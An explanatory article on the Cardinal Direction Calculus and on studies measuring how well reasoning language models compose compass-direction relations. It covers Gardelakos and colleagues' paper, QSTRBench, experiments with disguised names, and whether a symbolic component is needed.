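A calculus in this sense is a small set of relations with rules for reasoning about them. The Cardinal Direction Calculus has nine relations between two points: the eight directions and "same place". Its "north" is stricter than the everyday word, because a point x is north of y only if it lies exactly on the line running due north from y. A point even slightly east of that line is north-east of y. The other cardinal directions are also lines, so each intercardinal direction covers the whole quarter of the plane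 between two of them.

Coordinates make it easy to compose relations, which means working out how x relates to z from how x relates to y and how y relates to z. Each relation can be written as two signs, the first for east (+) or west (−) and the second for north (+) or south (−), with 0 for no difference. North is then (0,+), east is (+,0) and north-east is (+,+). Adding the signs on each axis composes two relations.

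If x is north of y and y is north of z, the sum is

(0,+) + (0,+) = (0,+)

and x can only be north of z. If x is north of y and y is east of z, the sum is

(0,+) + (+,0) = (+,+)

and x must be north-east of z.

Some compositions have several possible answers. If x is north of y but y is south of z, x could be north of z, south of z or in the same place, depending on the two distances. If x is north-east of y and y is south-west of z, both the north-south and east-west axes are uncertain, so all nine relations are possible.

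There are 9 × 9 = 81 compositions, of which 49 have one answer, 28 have three and 4 have nine. Anyone who works out each axis separately can solve all of them, but has to list every possible answer. Guessing is almost useless because nine relations can form 511 different lists.

### Seven reasoning models

Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, gave seven reasoning models all 81 compositions, three times each. They used a version of the calculus for regions instead of points, which changes some of the answers. If x is west of y and y is north of z, then x must be north-west of z if all three are points, but it could also be north of z if they are regions. For example, if z is a wide country and y is a town beyond its northern border, another town just west of y may still be directly north of the country.

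The researchers gave partial credit using the Jaccard index, which is the number of relations in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number in either. A model that answers "north-west" when the correct answer is "north-west or north" scores 1/2.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 99.66%. It made only two mistakes in 243 answers. One was to answer "north-west" to the question above, which would have been right for points. The other was to add "west" to a list that should have contained only south and south-west, which scored 2/3. Its average was therefore

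(243 − 1/2 − 1/3) / 243 = 0.9966

The paper's conclusion gives 99.41% instead, but that figure comes from a different test. The worst of the seven models, xAI's Grok 3 mini, scored 89.13%.

Gardelakos and colleagues then ran the test with disguised relation names, and again without definitions. They reported these average scores, in per cent, for four of the models:

| | Names and definitions given | Names disguised | Definitions withheld |
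|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.7 | 62.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8 | 86.1 | 21.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4 | 30.3 | 19.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 89.1 | 68.0 | 16.6 |

The researchers took the last column to mean that the models had no prior knowledge of the calculus. If so, the high scores in the first column did not come from a memorised table of answers. But the low scores in the last column don't show that the models couldn't combine directions. Without a definition, "north of" could mean anywhere roughly to the north, which would allow more answers. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly included north-east 110 times. Treating the regions as points would not explain such low scores, because the correct answers for points would still score 79% on this test.

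### Perfect scores in QSTRBench

In May 2026, Cohn and Blackwell published QSTRBench, which has 1,806 questions about nine calculi of space and time. The 99 questions on the Cardinal Direction Calculus use the version for points. They consist of the 81 compositions, 9 questions about how y relates to x given how x relates to y, and 9 about which relations could come next if the points moved smoothly. For example, a point north of another could next be north-east of it, north-west of it or in the same place. Cohn and Blackwell gave no partial credit, so an answer missing one relation counted as wrong.

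OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 questions correctly. GPT-5.2 at high effort did so in all three repeats. Four models could not work out that north followed by north gives only north. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.06 on QSTRBench as a whole, although it had been the best model on the large test in 2024.

No model scored as high on the whole benchmark as the best models did on directions. GPT-5.2 at high effort had the highest overall score, 0.92. It lost most of its marks on a calculus with 22 relations between regions, some of which have hollows that another region can enter.

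The results also suggest that working through a problem helps a lot. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on the whole benchmark and generated an average of 4,149 tokens per question. Its successor, GPT-5.1, generated only 24 and scored 0.22. GPT-5.2 generated 1,845 and scored 0.89 at its default effort. GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI model to adjust its own thinking time, and Cohn and Blackwell suggested that OpenAI was still refining how the model estimated a question's difficulty.

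This is better evidence than the large test provides because the instructions let the models write out their reasoning. However, GPT-5.1 may differ from the other two models in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. A run of GPT-5.1 with more reasoning effort would have helped, but Cohn and Blackwell did not report one.

Token counts are also hard to compare between companies. Grok 4 was among the best models, yet its recorded output was only about 25 tokens per question, probably because the count left out reasoning tokens.

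### Disguised and invented names

When Gardelakos and colleagues disguised the names of the relations, o3's score fell by 37 percentage points. A model that worked only from the definitions would have done equally well with any names, so o3 must have relied partly on familiar words such as "north". Relying on familiar words is different from recalling the answers. People would probably also find it easier to think about "north" than about an unfamiliar word with the same definition.

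The drop varied considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74%, 92% and 92% in its three runs with disguised names, so in two of them it lost less than two points. On RCC-8, a version of the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations, o3 scored 99.57% with the real names and 99.41% with disguised ones. Gardelakos and colleagues suggested that RCC-8 was in the training data of the models that did equally well with real and disguised names.

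Cohn and Blackwell had made up seven-letter words for their own version of this experiment, using letter patterns from *Pride and Prejudice*. For example, "asharge" meant that two regions were disconnected. They tested o1 on six calculi and found that the invented names generally made little difference. On the calculus with 22 relations, o1 did best with the invented names. This suggests that it could reason from definitions it had just read.

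When Cohn and Blackwell swapped the names of the RCC-8 relations, so that each familiar name had the wrong definition, o1 still scored 0.80. When they left out the definitions, it scored 0.81, presumably by relying on what it had learned about RCC-8 in training. These results suggest that o1 could use both recall and reasoning. But it made different mistakes depending on whether the names were words, symbols or invented names, which a purely formal reasoner would not do.

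The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cohn and Blackwell reported this comparison for six calculi, three about time and three about how regions overlap or touch, but none about compass directions. A model may lose more when an invented word replaces "north" than when one replaces a name such as "tangential proper part", because "north" has much more everyday meaning.

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell, 2025), a test that does use directions, gives some support for this. It has more than five million problems in which a model has to combine a chain of directions, and the length of the chain, the wording and the vocabulary can vary separately. The models handled changes of wording fairly well, but had trouble with unfamiliar words and longer chains.

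Even so, the best model in QSTRBench could reason about directions without their usual names. Another of the nine calculi, STAR, divides the space around a point into eight regions and numbers them from 0 to 7. GPT-5.2 at high effort was the only model to answer all 99 questions about STAR correctly, and it did so in all three repeats. Cohn and Blackwell concluded from such differences in performance between similar calculi that models do not generalise well from one way of describing space to another.

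### Two words or two steps

Most models did worse on intercardinal directions in the large test, and Cohn and Blackwell first suggested that the two-word names might confuse the models. In *QSTRBench* they developed their remark about extra effort into a second explanation, that these problems take two steps of reasoning, or "hops", instead of one. For example, to work out the direction of the lake from its north-east shore, a model has to reverse both north and east, rather than just east as it would from the east shore.

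The two explanations are hard to separate in English because the directions that require an extra step also have two-part names. Languages with single-word names for these directions, such as Finnish, Estonian and Breton, make a better test. The Finnish for north-east is *koillinen*, which contains neither *pohjoinen* (north) nor *itä* (east). If two-part names cause the difficulty, models should be as accurate on intercardinal directions as on cardinal ones in Finnish, but if the extra step causes it, the gap should remain because the geometry is the same.

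The test would have to compare the two kinds of direction within each language because, as Cohn and Blackwell pointed out, models may do worse overall in languages with less training text. If the gap disappeared in Finnish, that would be good evidence for the two-word explanation. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because *koillinen* is probably rarer than *pohjoinen* and a model might also rely on what it had learned about directions from English text.

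Invented names offer another way to test this, because they give every direction a single-word name. Cohn and Blackwell tried them with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With the ordinary names, it generated more tokens for intercardinal answers than for cardinal ones. With invented names, the pattern held only partly, and south was an exception. This is weak support for the two-step explanation, since it comes from one model and measures effort instead of accuracy. The definition of an intercardinal direction also has two conditions, which may take more tokens to work through whatever the direction is called.

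McPheat and colleagues tested models in English, Hindi and Swedish, and according to Cohn and Blackwell, the models did worst in Swedish. This result doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because Swedish intercardinal names are also compounds (*nordost* for north-east). Gyftou and colleagues, including Cohn and Blackwell, presented a cross-linguistic evaluation of direction reasoning at the 2026 Conference on Spatial Information Theory.

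### Whether models need a symbolic component

In their 2025 paper, Cohn and Blackwell wrote that many people doubt language models will ever reason reliably without a symbolic component, which is a program that applies explicit rules, such as the addition of signs above. Such programs already exist for most of the calculi in QSTRBench, and Cohn and Blackwell noted that these programs would answer every question correctly if someone translated the questions into the required notation. The programs cannot process ordinary English, so the idea is to have a language model translate the questions and a logic program do the reasoning.

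Cohn and Blackwell's evidence came from StepGame, the test with chains of up to ten steps. In 2024, Li, Hogg and Cohn corrected some errors in it and solved it almost perfectly by having GPT-3 translate the problems for a logic program to solve. They also tried GPT-4 without a logic program, using a method that explores several lines of reasoning. Gardelakos and colleagues report that this method scored up to 90%, even on complex problems.

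But a logic program cannot correct a bad translation, and a single wrong statement can ruin the answer. The risk grows with the number of statements. If a model translates each statement correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all the statements right in

0.99^10 = 0.90

of problems with ten statements, but in only

0.99^100 = 0.37

of problems with a hundred. McPheat and colleagues tested chains of up to a hundred steps, and performance fell as the chains grew longer, whether the model reasoned alone or only translated for a logic program.

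The perfect scores in QSTRBench are evidence against the sceptics Cohn and Blackwell mentioned. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 297 questions about the Cardinal Direction Calculus without a logic program, which those sceptics might not have expected. Memorisation may have helped, because researchers published the table of compositions long ago, but GPT-5.2 was given the definitions and needed only to add signs.

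However, each of these questions needs at most one composition, and long chains require much greater reliability. If its errors were independent, a model that got 1% of questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering 297 in a row correctly. With the same 1% error rate, it would complete 100 compositions without a mistake only 37% of the time, the same as the translator in the example above.
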